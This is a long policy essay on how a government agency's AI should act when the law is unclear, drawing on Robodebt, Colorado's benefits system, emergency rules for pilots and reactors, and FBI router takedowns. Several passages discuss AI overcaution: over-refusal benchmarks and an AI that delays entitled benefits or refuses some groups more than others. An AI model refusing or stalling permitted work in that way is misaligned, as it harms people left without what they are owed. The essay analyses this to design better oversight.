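The dispute over food benefits was the closest parallel to the benefits agency's problem. In late October the Agriculture Department announced that it would not pay the benefits on 1 November. Some states planned to pay them with other funds. According to PolitiFact, the administration was fighting in court to avoid using emergency money for the payments. Each side could argue that the law required what it wanted, but families who needed groceries that week could not wait for the dispute to be settled.

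These costs are only a rough guide to what a waiting AI would do. In a funding lapse, officials know that the money is missing, and their doubts are mainly about the exceptions. A public AI would usually stop one type of action, not a whole agency. But if a funding lapse put the agency's lawyers on furlough, nobody could answer the AI's questions, and each new doubt would freeze more of its work until Congress passed a budget. An agency whose AI stops when the law is unclear would have to keep at least a few of those lawyers on its list of emergency staff.

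### Exceptions for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power have strict rules that also specify in advance when someone may break them. Under section 91.3(b) of the US aviation regulations, a pilot in command who faces an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action may deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot needs no approval and must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if the agency requests one.

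A nuclear plant has less freedom. Section 50.54(x) of the nuclear regulations lets it depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency only if public health and safety immediately require it and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the step beforehand. If the step departs from the technical specifications, the plant must also notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical and within an hour at most.

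The difference makes sense because a pilot may have seconds and nobody to ask, while a reactor's control room has a senior operator available at all times. In both cases, an identifiable person who could lose their licence takes responsibility. That person must decide whether there is a danger and what would reduce it, but neither rule requires them to work out what a disputed phrase means during the emergency.

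The nuclear rule is the better model for a public AI because, unlike a pilot, the AI has no licence to lose and is not in physical danger itself. An AI that defends a hospital's network might find an intruder in a contractor's machine and be unsure whether the agency may legally disconnect the machine. The exception could allow the AI to disconnect it with the duty officer's approval if patients are in danger and no clearly lawful step would protect them in time. The AI would have to tell counsel within an hour and reconnect the machine if counsel objected. Attacks that move too quickly for a duty officer to approve a response would still need responses approved in advance.

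Exceptions tend to grow, as the emergency wiretap figures after 2001 suggest. An agency could limit that by publishing how often its AI used an exception and how often reviewers later agreed that there had been an emergency. The agency should also exclude emergencies it caused by ignoring a question for months.

### Needless refusal

An AI that holds back too readily can do harm even where the law is clear. O'Keefe and colleagues report a concern, discussed at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, that an autonomous weapon could endanger the human allies relying on it by wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target. They also note that developers already have to balance "overrefusal", which makes a system less useful without making it safer, against "underrefusal", which lets it help with foreseeable harm. How well developers strike that balance for illegal requests may determine whether people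 accept law-following AI.

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, asks in its research agenda when an AI should be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. Its answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. People often can't predict how a law will apply to particular facts, and nobody expects them to comply perfectly. Some disobedience also helps legal systems develop, since a court may never reconsider a bad rule that everyone obeys. This argument about legal development seems weak for a government's own AI, because citizens who test a law risk a penalty themselves, but when an agency tests one, the people it governs bear the risk. The argument from uncertainty is much stronger, because an AI that refused whenever it saw any chance of illegality would do very little.

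The same agenda says that perhaps the most significant objection to the whole proposal is its effect on government's ability to adopt AI quickly. It expresses optimism that good design can meet this objection, but leaves the design to later work.

Research on needless refusal has focused more on requests that seem dangerous than on requests that raise legal doubt. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, a Meta model of that year, fully refused 38% of them when it ran with Meta's standard instructions, and far fewer without those instructions. A year later, Cui and colleagues found in a larger test, OR-Bench, that models which refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Models have changed greatly since then, so these percentages are a poor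 guide to current systems. But the effect of Meta's instructions suggests that an agency telling its AI to "stop if in doubt" could cause needless refusals.

An instruction to do nothing until the law is clear makes each false alarm more harmful. A false alarm under escalation mainly wastes a lawyer's time, but a default to inaction also leaves a household waiting for something it was plainly entitled to.

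Some households may wait longer than others. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report describes an AI that has learned to associate men with violent crime, and so refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. The benefits AI might similarly delay cases involving foreign documents or unusual names, without being told to treat those households differently.

The agency could add test files on which several lawyers agree that the law is clear, half just inside the limits of an existing ruling and half just outside. A second run with only the nationalities changed would show whether the AI delays decisions more for some households than others. After deployment, the agency should publish how many decisions are on hold, for how long, and how many completed holds ended with the AI doing what it would have done on the first day.

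## Legal rulings that engineers can apply and lawyers can check

An AI that defaults to inaction can act once an interpreter gives it an answer, but it can still misapply that answer. Suppose an engineer at the benefits agency sets the AI to count the eight weeks in counsel's rule from the date on the payroll record, which is already six weeks old when it arrives. A mismatch the agency first saw three weeks ago then looks nine weeks old, so the AI suspends the payment. The household loses money that counsel meant to protect, even though counsel read the statute correctly and the AI followed its instruction.

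Few interpreters know both the law and the software well enough to prevent such mistakes. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), a research agenda for the small field that joins the two, remarks that "because Congress said so" is a good answer in law but not in the study of programming languages. Programmers also have to choose a definite meaning for words that lawyers can leave for the next reader to interpret.

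### How Robodebt calculated debts

A correct reading of the law existed before Australia's Robodebt scheme started, but the scheme never followed it. From 2015 to 2019, it demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, established how this happened.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave earnings for a whole year. *Justice for Robodebt*, a lecture by the senior barrister who assisted the inquiry (Greggery, 2023), describes the method. A computer compared the tax data with what the recipient had declared and told the recipient to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient gave no explanation or accepted the tax figure, the system spread the earnings evenly over a period, often the employment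 dates that the employer had given. If the fortnightly average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated this as an overpayment and raised a debt.

That works for someone with a steady wage. Suppose, though, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. If her employer gave the whole year as the employment period, the system spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (the real rules were more complicated), she appears to have been overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for A$5,200, although the agency had paid her the right amount.

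Many recipients had irregular earnings, partly because the government had encouraged part-time and casual work. Peter Whiteford, who advised the Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients into such work. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income.

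### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services paid the benefits and wanted the scheme, while Social Services advised on policy and law. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, traces the proposal from one department to the other. In June 2014 Human Services officials wrote that "legislation itself is not a barrier", citing a section that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. The officials behind the idea were not lawyers. One of their colleagues was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

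That November, lawyers at Social Services correctly advised that a debt based on spreading annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services' own analysis in 2014 also found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff had worked out by hand. The figure doesn't measure the size of the differences, and some may have been a few dollars, but a method that is almost always wrong is a poor basis for billing people.

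LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that there is no evidence Social Services passed on the advice at the time. The advice's conclusion did reach Human Services in January 2015, in an emailed list of objections. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief to the minister. The final brief, which the minister signed on 20 February, still made clear that the law would have to change. Six days later, a draft of the Cabinet paper stated that it would not. Greggery found no clear explanation for the change from anybody in either department.

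On 25 March the Cabinet committee that controls spending approved the scheme. The paper it was given didn't mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Human Services hoped to save an estimated A$1.2 billion gross by reviewing 866,857 people, according to slides for the same lecture, James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*.

The government had a second chance to address the legal problem in January 2017, when public criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, to investigate. A lawyer at Human Services wrote that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. At Social Services, the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice now wrote an opinion contradicting it. The inquiry concluded that this second opinion was wrong and that a more senior official had pressured her. In April,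 the Ombudsman found that the system complied with the law, and the scheme continued.

It took a lawsuit to stop the debt scheme. Early in 2019 a university student, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court to declare her debt unlawful. Human Services reduced the debt to zero, and the two sides then argued over whether her case still had any point. A second woman then sued, and the department could not eliminate her debt by recalculating it. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's top courtroom lawyer, advised that averaging alone was not a proper legal basis for a debt. According to Lawyers Weekly, Human Services did not tell Social Services about that advice for six weeks. The government conceded the second case that November, five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem.

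### What the scheme cost

Counts of the people affected vary. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and quotes a minister who counted 433,000 victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 people. The larger figures presumably include people who received a demand but never paid.

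TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. A 2020 settlement covered more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, another A$400 million in unlawful demands, and A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, much of it a return of money the victims had paid. The total is twice the gross savings that Human Services had predicted.

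### What the inquiry found about the lawyers

Departmental lawyers could stop an unwelcome opinion from having any effect by never finalising it. Greggery says the inquiry uncovered a practice of obtaining legal advice in draft and leaving it there if it looked bad for the department. The inquiry also found that if Social Services had shared the advice it received from an outside firm, Clayton Utz, in August 2018, Human Services should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner. Holmes called the departments' legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

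In a chapter that was at first sealed, the inquiry also found that the chief counsel of Human Services had dishonestly withheld advice in 2017 because she thought senior officials did not want it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined her conduct and that of five others named in the chapter. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the Cabinet paper, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the chief counsel.

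To keep legal advice from being lost, the inquiry recommended that departments finalize draft opinions within three months or record why they had not. Budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. Agencies that automate decisions would publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and the government would consider creating a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all but one of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by 2026 the government had implemented those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

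More technical knowledge would probably not have prevented Robodebt. Human Services knew from its own figures that averaging was unreliable, and some officials concealed it. It would have been more useful to prevent the computer from applying any reading of the law without a signed ruling in a public register. The June 2014 misreading would then have needed a lawyer's signature, and the November advice would have been on record beside it. This safeguard has limits, because in 2017 pressure did produce the opinion that officials wanted.

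### Colorado's incorrect rules

Colorado had a similar problem without the concealment. Danielle Citron, a law professor, reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had encoded hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that were not in the law. Citron objected that such code changes public policy without the notice and debate a new rule would require. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which looks back at several benefits systems from this period, attributes the erroneous rules more often to mistakes or inattention.

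Caseworkers could not easily catch the errors. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) found that one moderately complex application could take them through 80 screens and require them to copy data by hand between screens. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for mistakes in processing food benefits. According to ArcaMax, a 2023 state audit found problems in 90% of the notices it sampled and attributed them partly to a design that filled in the wrong dates. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered a redesign that replaces the technology and keeps the state, rather than a supplier, in charge of its direction.

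In Texas, the facts are still in dispute. The advocacy group Upturn (2024) complained that a system built by Deloitte, which also worked on Colorado's, does not automate the eligibility rules accurately.

### Putting a lawyer in the room

The obvious remedy is to have lawyers and programmers work together, but in France, according to *Catala* (2021), they mostly work in sequence. An agency's lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification, and programmers turn the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. Any mistake in the specification therefore ends up in the program. *Catala* proposes a programming language that sets the code beside the legal text, so that a lawyer and a programmer can go through both together. The programmer still writes the code, while the lawyer watches and reviews it.

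A 2024 experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Nel Escher and three co-authors asked 15 teams to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards harsher than the statute's. Teams with legal experts made these errors too, because their members misunderstood one another. Participants did not notice the errors in their own tools.

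Fifteen teams working on one statute can't show how much a lawyer helps, and experienced colleagues might do better than people brought together for a study. But the study suggests that a team is a bad judge of its own translation. A lawyer who has worked out an instruction with an engineer will tend to read into it what they intended. Someone needs to compare the system's behaviour with answers that counsel wrote beforehand.

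This comparison matters even more with an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language. A lawyer with help can read a conventional program line by line and find the false income limit, but a language model has no such line. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Only tests could show whether it had learned the right ones.

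### A ruling with worked cases

At the benefits agency, counsel would attach worked cases to the ruling before any engineer drafted the instruction. Each case would give the facts and the correct result. Near misses, which differ from another case in one fact, are especially useful because they show exactly where the ruling stops applying.

| Facts | Counsel's answer |
|---|---|
| Mismatch first seen 63 days ago, no children | Suspension allowed |
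| First seen 57 days ago, no children | Suspension allowed |
| First seen 56 days ago, no children | Not allowed, because the rule requires more than eight weeks |
| First seen 21 days ago, payroll record dated 63 days ago | Not allowed, because the count starts when the agency sees the mismatch |
| First seen 63 days ago, child born last week | Not allowed |
| First seen 63 days ago, claimant has sent a dismissal letter | Ask counsel |

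The fourth case would have caught the engineer's mistake about dates. The last tells the AI where the ruling does not settle the matter.

An engineer then writes the instruction and lists every choice that the ruling left open, such as whether a child who lives with the claimant every other week counts, and counsel answer in writing. *Programming Languages and Law* observes that formalizing a body of law forces people to understand it far more deeply, and some of these questions will probably lead counsel to revise the ruling. Simulated interpreters like those of He and colleagues could help here. The engineer should use ordinary code to count days, because it gives the same answer every time, and use the AI for tasks such as deciding whether a letter explains the mismatch.

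The agency needs two tests. The first checks whether the AI does what counsel said. The engineer runs it on the worked cases, further near misses that counsel have kept back, and 100 files chosen at random. The second checks whether the ruling produces sensible results, using old files in which investigators have already established whether there was an overpayment. Robodebt would have passed the first test easily, since the computer averaged incomes as officials intended. It failed the second in 2014, and the scheme went ahead because no rule set a consequence for failing. The agency should therefore set a pass mark before it sees any results.

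Counsel sign the test results, and the AI can't load the instruction without that signature. The results are modest evidence. Even if the AI handles all 100 random files correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean roughly 1,500 wrong decisions among 51,000 households, or 30 among the first 1,000, so the agency still needs a maximum number of suspensions. The signature should cover only the version of the AI that the agency tested. When a supplier updates the model, the engineer can rerun all the tests in about an hour, and counsel need to read only the answers that changed.

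Nobody appears to have timed such a procedure for a public AI, so these figures are estimates:

| Step | Who does it | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Write 20 worked cases | Counsel | 3 hours |
| Write the instruction and list the open choices | Engineer | 3 hours |
| Settle those choices | Both | 1 hour |
| Run the tests | Engineer | 1 hour |
| Read the results and sign | Counsel | 4 hours |

The total is 12 hours, or about two working days including the time people spend waiting for each other. Each failed test might add half a day. A benefits agency has time for this, since counsel already have two days to rule. An AI that defends a network can't wait that long, so engineers would have to test its pre-approved responses ahead of time. If counsel make a new ruling during an attack, the AI should apply it to that incident only, and the full tests can follow the next day.

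### Technical help for each interpreter

Counsel could share an office with one or two engineers who know the database. This is the fastest arrangement, because counsel can ask about the six-week payroll lag and get an answer in minutes. But it requires staff that many agencies lack. Ho and colleagues describe how governments for decades denied agencies the technical resources to modernize.

The engineers should answer to counsel, not to the managers who want the suspensions. At Human Services, the idea of averaging came from a branch under pressure to carry out more compliance checks. In 2017, an employee who understood the system wrote to the head of the department that a message to staff about it was misleading, but Greggery says the department practically ignored her. An engineer in the legal office could at least have raised the problem with a lawyer.

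Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal judges can appoint their own expert after hearing from the parties, who can then question the expert under oath. This makes the expert's influence unusually visible. It also takes time, because the judge has to find someone suitable, arrange payment, and let both sides respond, and an expert who is new to the payroll database may need weeks to understand it. Judges rarely use this power, but they may need it more often for public AI now that they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

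Some legislatures have had their own technical staff. The US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, governed by a board with equal numbers from each party, from 1972 until it ended the office's funding in 1995. The office's studies often took more than a year, which is far too slow for a ruling that lapses in 90 days. The bipartisan board is worth copying, but a successor would need a narrower task and permanent access to agencies' systems.

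Courts and legislatures could save most of that time by reusing the agency's tests. If the register contains the worked cases, the instruction and the results, a court's expert can add 20 new cases suggested by the households' lawyer and rerun the set in a day. A legislative office could do the same and send members a one-page summary of what changed. Neither should rely on the agency's cases alone, because counsel may have overlooked the same people in both the ruling and the cases.

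### When the expert decides

An engineer can settle a legal question without appearing to. Suppose an engineer tells counsel that the system can't distinguish people with irregular wages from everyone else, so counsel write a ruling that ignores irregular wages. Perhaps the system really can't, or perhaps the feature would take three weeks to add. If it would take three weeks, the engineer has in effect decided that accuracy for those households isn't worth the delay. A second engineer should check any claim that something is impossible, and the first should have to say what making it possible would require.

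The open choices in an instruction carry the same risk. How the AI stores a date is a technical matter, but the choice of which day the eight weeks begin changes who loses money. Counsel should make every choice that has this kind of effect, even when the engineer has a sensible suggestion. Writing the worked cases first also helps, because counsel then commit to answers before they learn which are easy to program.

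Engineers should have a part in the legal discussion. The eight-week limit exists only because somebody explained the payroll lag, and a lawyer who ignored technical facts would write a worse ruling. But counsel must be able to give the reason for a ruling themselves, in the register, in words that a claimant could challenge.

The more likely failure is that a tired lawyer signs whatever comes back. The agency can measure this by planting five wrong results among the 100 that counsel review. If counsel find only one of the five, their signature is weak evidence that the other results are correct. The register could also record how often counsel change the engineer's draft. If they change nothing in 50 rulings, either the engineers draft exceptionally well or the engineers, rather than counsel, are interpreting the statute.

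## The designs compared on three cases

Tests can show that an AI follows counsel's ruling, but not that counsel read the statute correctly. Until a court or legislature has checked the reading, the agency has to act on it or wait, and either choice may be a mistake. A short formula helps compare the two choices. It is a simplification, not an established legal test, and the dollar figures used below are invented.

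### What waiting costs and what acting costs

Suppose counsel have permitted an action, and q is the chance that it is lawful. If it is lawful, each day of delay costs D. If it isn't, acting costs H a day until review, plus a one-off irreversible harm R. Review takes T days. The expected costs are:

Waiting: qDT

Acting: (1 − q)(HT + R)

Let q be 0.9, D $10,000, H $20,000 and R $2 million. Waiting then costs $9,000 a day. Acting costs $2,000 a day, plus $200,000 for the 10% risk of the $2 million harm, however short the review is. The two costs are equal when the review takes 200,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 29, days. If the court takes 10 days, waiting costs $90,000 and acting costs $220,000, so the agency should wait. If the court takes 60 days, waiting costs $540,000 and acting costs $320,000, so the agency should act.

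When a court is slow, there is therefore a stronger case for acting on an interpretation of the law that nobody has reviewed. A government that left judgeships vacant would slow the court down, and so make its own lawyers' interim rulings look more reasonable.

Without R, both sides of the comparison are multiplied by T, the length of review, so it cancels. Acting then has the lower expected loss whenever qD is greater than (1 − q)H. In the example, that means whenever q is above two-thirds, whether the court takes a day or a year. A faster court would still limit the damage from a mistake, but its speed affects the choice only when acting could do irreversible harm.

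### The rule for preliminary injunctions

US judges make a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put the choice into algebra. A small maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and a district judge had ordered it to keep the distributor on until trial. Posner, writing for the appeals court that upheld the order, stated that a judge should grant an injunction only if

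P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Suppose a household asks a judge to stop the benefits AI. Its chance of winning is 1 − q, its harm without an injunction is HT + R, and the agency's harm from an injunction is DT. Under Posner's rule, the judge should stop the AI in exactly the cases where waiting does less expected harm than letting the AI act. Since the rule counts only irreparable harm, D and H should exclude any money that the losing side will repay in full.

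The distributor had posted a $5 million bond that the manufacturer could claim against if the injunction proved mistaken. An agency would lower H in the same way if it set money aside for wrongly suspended households and got it to them in time.

Judge Luther Swygert dissented, partly because the majority never put a number on any of its variables, and he doubted that anyone could. Mullenix, in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987), objected to the formula's uncertain probabilities and "illusory objectivity". Posner had said that the formula was only a compact statement of the factors judges already weigh, not a new legal standard, and he accepted that judges usually can't quantify them.

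This objection is partly weaker for a public AI, because an agency that has suspended 1,000 households can measure some of the harm, while a judge with one case and little time cannot. It is also partly stronger, because a judge who distrusts the arithmetic can ignore it, while an AI might apply one bad guess to every file. People should use the formula to find out which number matters most, but the AI should not use it to authorize its own actions.

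### What the formula leaves out

The estimate of q comes from the lawyers who gave permission, and few lawyers who have just signed a ruling would put its chances at 60%. With the other figures unchanged, the answer depends heavily on q:

| Chance that the action is lawful | Waiting is cheaper if review takes less than |
|---|---|
| 95% | 12 days |
| 90% | 29 days |
| 80% | 100 days |
| 75% | 200 days |
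| 66% | Any length of time |

If counsel put q at 90% when it is really 75%, the agency will act without waiting for any review that takes longer than a month, although it would do better to wait up to 200 days. Somebody other than counsel should therefore estimate q, based on how often reviewers have upheld similar rulings. A new system has no such record, so the estimate could start from Barnett and Walker's 65.9% for new agency readings, which is probably a little low.

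The formula also adds up dollars regardless of who loses them. Delay often costs taxpayers a fraction of a cent each, while a wrongful suspension falls on a few households with no savings.

The formula leaves out legitimacy. A low expected cost doesn't give an official the right to decide, and the formula gives the same result whether q comes from a published ruling by a lawyer who can't easily be dismissed or from a secret memo.

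Finally, the formula assumes that nobody learns anything before day T. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) treats learning as one of a judge's three main considerations, along with the harm from acting and the harm from not acting. Bray argues that a preliminary injunction is mainly meant to protect the court's ability to give a useful remedy later. He thinks judges should put less weight on guessing who will win and design their orders to help them learn more as the case goes on. An agency can follow the same advice by starting with a small batch of cases.

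The formula gives very different answers in three cases:

| Action | q | D | H | R | Waiting is cheaper if review takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one household's benefits | 0.70 | $10 | $15 | $300 | 36 days |
| Removing malware from 600 private routers | 0.90 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | About an hour |
| Deleting old public records | 0.95 | $200 | $0 | $5 million | 3.6 years |

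### Suspending benefits

Suppose a household receives $20 a day, and the agency expects to recover about half of any overpayment later. Each day of delay costs the agency $10. If the suspension proves unlawful, the agency repays the benefit, but late fees and hardship have cost the household another $15 a day. A 2% chance of an eviction that costs the household $15,000 adds $300 to its expected loss.

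If the eight-week rule has a 70% chance of being lawful, the agency should wait for a court that rules within 36 days and suspend if the court takes longer. The European Court of Justice takes 17 months on average, so the agency should suspend rather than wait for it. But if a dollar lost by a poor household counts as much as two dollars lost by the treasury, waiting costs $7 a day and suspending costs $9 a day plus $180, so waiting is cheaper no matter how long the court takes. Because the decision depends on how much weight household losses get, a legislature should set that weight.

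The $300 figure is also too simple, because landlords don't evict people on the first day. A suspension that ends before the next rent payment is due does much less lasting harm than one that lasts through three payments.

Under an interim ruling, counsel could answer in two days. The AI would write to all 51,000 households and suspend payments to up to 1,000 of them. That cap limits the damage, but those families would lose income, perhaps for the 90 days that a legislature has to vote, because of a ruling by lawyers who work for the agency.

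Tiered escalation would send the question about the first 1,000 households to central government lawyers, who have ten working days to answer. By the same arithmetic, waiting those two weeks costs $98 a household, compared with $153 for suspending at once. This assumes the lawyers answer correctly, which they won't always do. The question about all 51,000 households would go to a court while payments continued.

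A default to inaction would protect every household until a court or legislature ruled. If the eight-week rule proved lawful, the delay would cost the agency about $510,000 a day, or $46 million over 90 days. Some legislatures might accept that cost, but it is high for a question that other lawyers could examine in two weeks.

Escalation fits this case best. The AI can send its letters straight away, and the replies will give the higher lawyers better facts than counsel had.

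### Removing malware from private routers

Suppose a public AI discovers that foreign hackers control 600 home routers. It can delete the hackers' software remotely within seconds. Under the law, officials can "seize" malicious data with a warrant, but it is unclear whether deleting a file on somebody else's machine counts as a seizure.

The FBI has already done this kind of work under human direction. According to the law firm DWW, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, took effect on 1 December 2016 and covers remote searches. If hackers have damaged computers in five or more federal court districts, one magistrate judge (a junior federal judge) can authorize a search of all of them. The Justice Department had argued that investigators might otherwise need up to 94 warrants at once.

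| Operation | Routers in the United States | What the FBI did | How owners could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV Botnet, warrant sought December 2023 | Hundreds, made by Cisco and NetGear | Deleted malware and blocked the hackers' traffic | Restart the router |
| Dying Ember, January 2024 | Hundreds, made by Ubiquiti | Copied and deleted stolen and malicious files, and blocked remote management | Change the settings or do a factory reset |
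| Masquerade, announced April 2026 | Number not published; TP-Link routers in more than 23 states | Collected evidence, removed the hackers' internet settings and closed their way in | Change the settings or do a factory reset |

Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the first group of routers to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. Russian military intelligence had used the other two groups. According to the Justice Department, the FBI counted more than 1,000 compromised routers worldwide in the second operation. MeriTalk reported that officials did not reveal how many routers they had targeted in the third.

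The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, dated 6 December 2023, sets out the terms the FBI wanted for the KV Botnet:

- The FBI could repeat its commands for 14 days, at any time of day or night.
- It could send them only to infected routers. It could not take any physical property or, beyond the listed steps, copy any content.
- It could delay telling owners for up to 60 days. The limit is normally 30, but a judge may allow longer if the facts justify it.
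- It would then notify owners through their internet providers, with a copy of the warrant, and post a notice on its website.

The FBI applied for permission to "seize the Target Devices by deleting the KV Botnet malware". Rule 41 refers to a warrant "to seize or copy electronically stored information", and many people would not describe deleting a file as seizing a router. So the FBI needed an interpretation of the law as well as a finding of fact. It got both from a magistrate judge who had heard only its side, since the owners didn't know that their routers were infected.

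An owner who disliked the FBI's intrusion could reverse it just by restarting the router, but this also carried a risk. According to a second KV Botnet affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice, a restart would undo the blocks and leave the router open to reinfection.

Investigators could leave most private devices alone where they could reach the hackers' control points. In an earlier operation, the Justice Department removed malware from the firewall devices that Russian hackers used to command a botnet. This cut the hackers off from thousands of infected machines without investigators having to access those machines. An AI should have to look for such a route before it asks to access devices in people's homes.

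A Canadian court has allowed similar measures, and its case shows that a court can give permission quickly and still take a long time to explain it. The Hacker News' *Canada’s Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026) describes a warrant of 1 May 2024 that let the country's intelligence service clean infected servers, routers, doorbells and televisions. Narcity's *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* (2026) explains that the measures would probably have been crimes without a warrant. The first warrant lasted 120 days, and the court renewed it for another 120. The judge gave her classified reasons in February 2026, and the public saw a redacted version that June, more than two years after the warrant.

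On the invented figures, each day of delay costs $50,000 while the hackers keep working. A mistaken deletion costs little if the FBI or an AI has tested the commands, so under the formula it is better to act at once unless a judge can answer within about an hour. Waiting one day for a warrant has an expected cost of $45,000, against about $2,000 for acting immediately. The difference of roughly $43,000 seems worth paying to have a judge consider the case before the government alters private property, though the formula can't show that it is.

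An interim ruling would be quickest, but it couldn't replace the warrant. The FBI accepts in its application that deleting the malware interferes with the owners' property enough for the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, to apply. If the hackers moved their traffic to a channel that the warrant didn't clearly cover after a judge had signed it, counsel could rule within minutes on whether the AI was allowed to block the traffic, and tell the judge the next morning.

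The FBI's practice most resembles escalation to a judge, which need not be slow. An agent swore to the KV Botnet application by telephone. The US government and its allies had publicly warned about the hackers more than six months earlier, on 24 May 2023. The FBI had since identified infected routers and tested its commands on every Cisco and NetGear model it found. A day in court would have added little to that time. An AI might do the same preparation in an afternoon, though, and the judge's review would then be the slowest step.

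Investigators with short warrants also have to return to court for new ones. In a 2024 case about different malware, the Justice Department requested a ninth warrant in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. Each request gives a judge a chance to ask what went wrong last time, although the judge may review a ninth request less carefully.

A default to inaction does worst in this case. If the AI had to wait until an appeals court defined "seize", the hackers could use the routers for another year. The agency could warn the public and ask people to restart their routers, but owners who have never heard of the malware have little reason to respond. The hackers could also reinfect the routers that were restarted.

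### Deleting public records

The third case is the reverse of the second. Suppose a statute lets an agency destroy records "no longer needed for current business". Counsel decide that this covers the files of households whose benefit claims closed five years ago. The agency's AI could erase two million of these files overnight, and storing them costs $200 a day.

Even if counsel are 95% likely to be right, waiting is better for any review shorter than about 3.6 years. At 99%, that limit falls to about eight months, so a small increase in counsel's stated confidence removes most of the protection. Counsel may be under the most pressure to sound certain when the files contain something embarrassing, such as evidence that earlier suspensions were wrong.

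The $5 million for R is also little more than a guess. Most old files have no value, but a few may decide a lawsuit or a public inquiry, and nobody can tell which before reading them. Robodebt's investigators relied on old drafts and emails that a department clearing out its files might have deleted.

An interim ruling doesn't work for deletion, because the ruling can expire after 30 days but the files can't be recovered. The deletion could also prevent the review, since a claimant who needed a file to prove an injury might no longer be able to show that the file existed. Bray justifies preliminary injunctions on the ground that a court can't give a useful remedy after one side has destroyed the thing in dispute, and that reason applies strongly here.

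Escalation would send the question straight to a court, because the routing rule gives irreparable harm the highest rating. That suits these two million files, but the rule would also send a court every duplicate e-mail an office wanted to delete, so standing rules have to cover ordinary deletion. US federal agencies already work roughly this way. They can normally destroy records only under a schedule that the national archivist has approved after public notice and a chance to comment.

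A default to inaction fits this case best. The AI keeps the files until a court or legislature has settled what the phrase means, which costs the public $200 a day. The AI can also move the files to cheaper storage and lock them so that staff can't browse them.

Locking the files helps when privacy law may require deletion. A former claimant may have a right to make the agency erase her medical history, and the risk of a leak grows the longer the agency keeps it. If the law is unclear, the agency could encrypt her file and give the only key to a court until the question is settled. This would reduce the risk of a leak while preserving the evidence.

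### The three designs side by side

| Design | Urgency | Accountability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim ruling by agency counsel | Best. An answer takes minutes to two days | Weak until review, because counsel answer to the people who want the action | Good on the agency's own systems, if engineers work with counsel |
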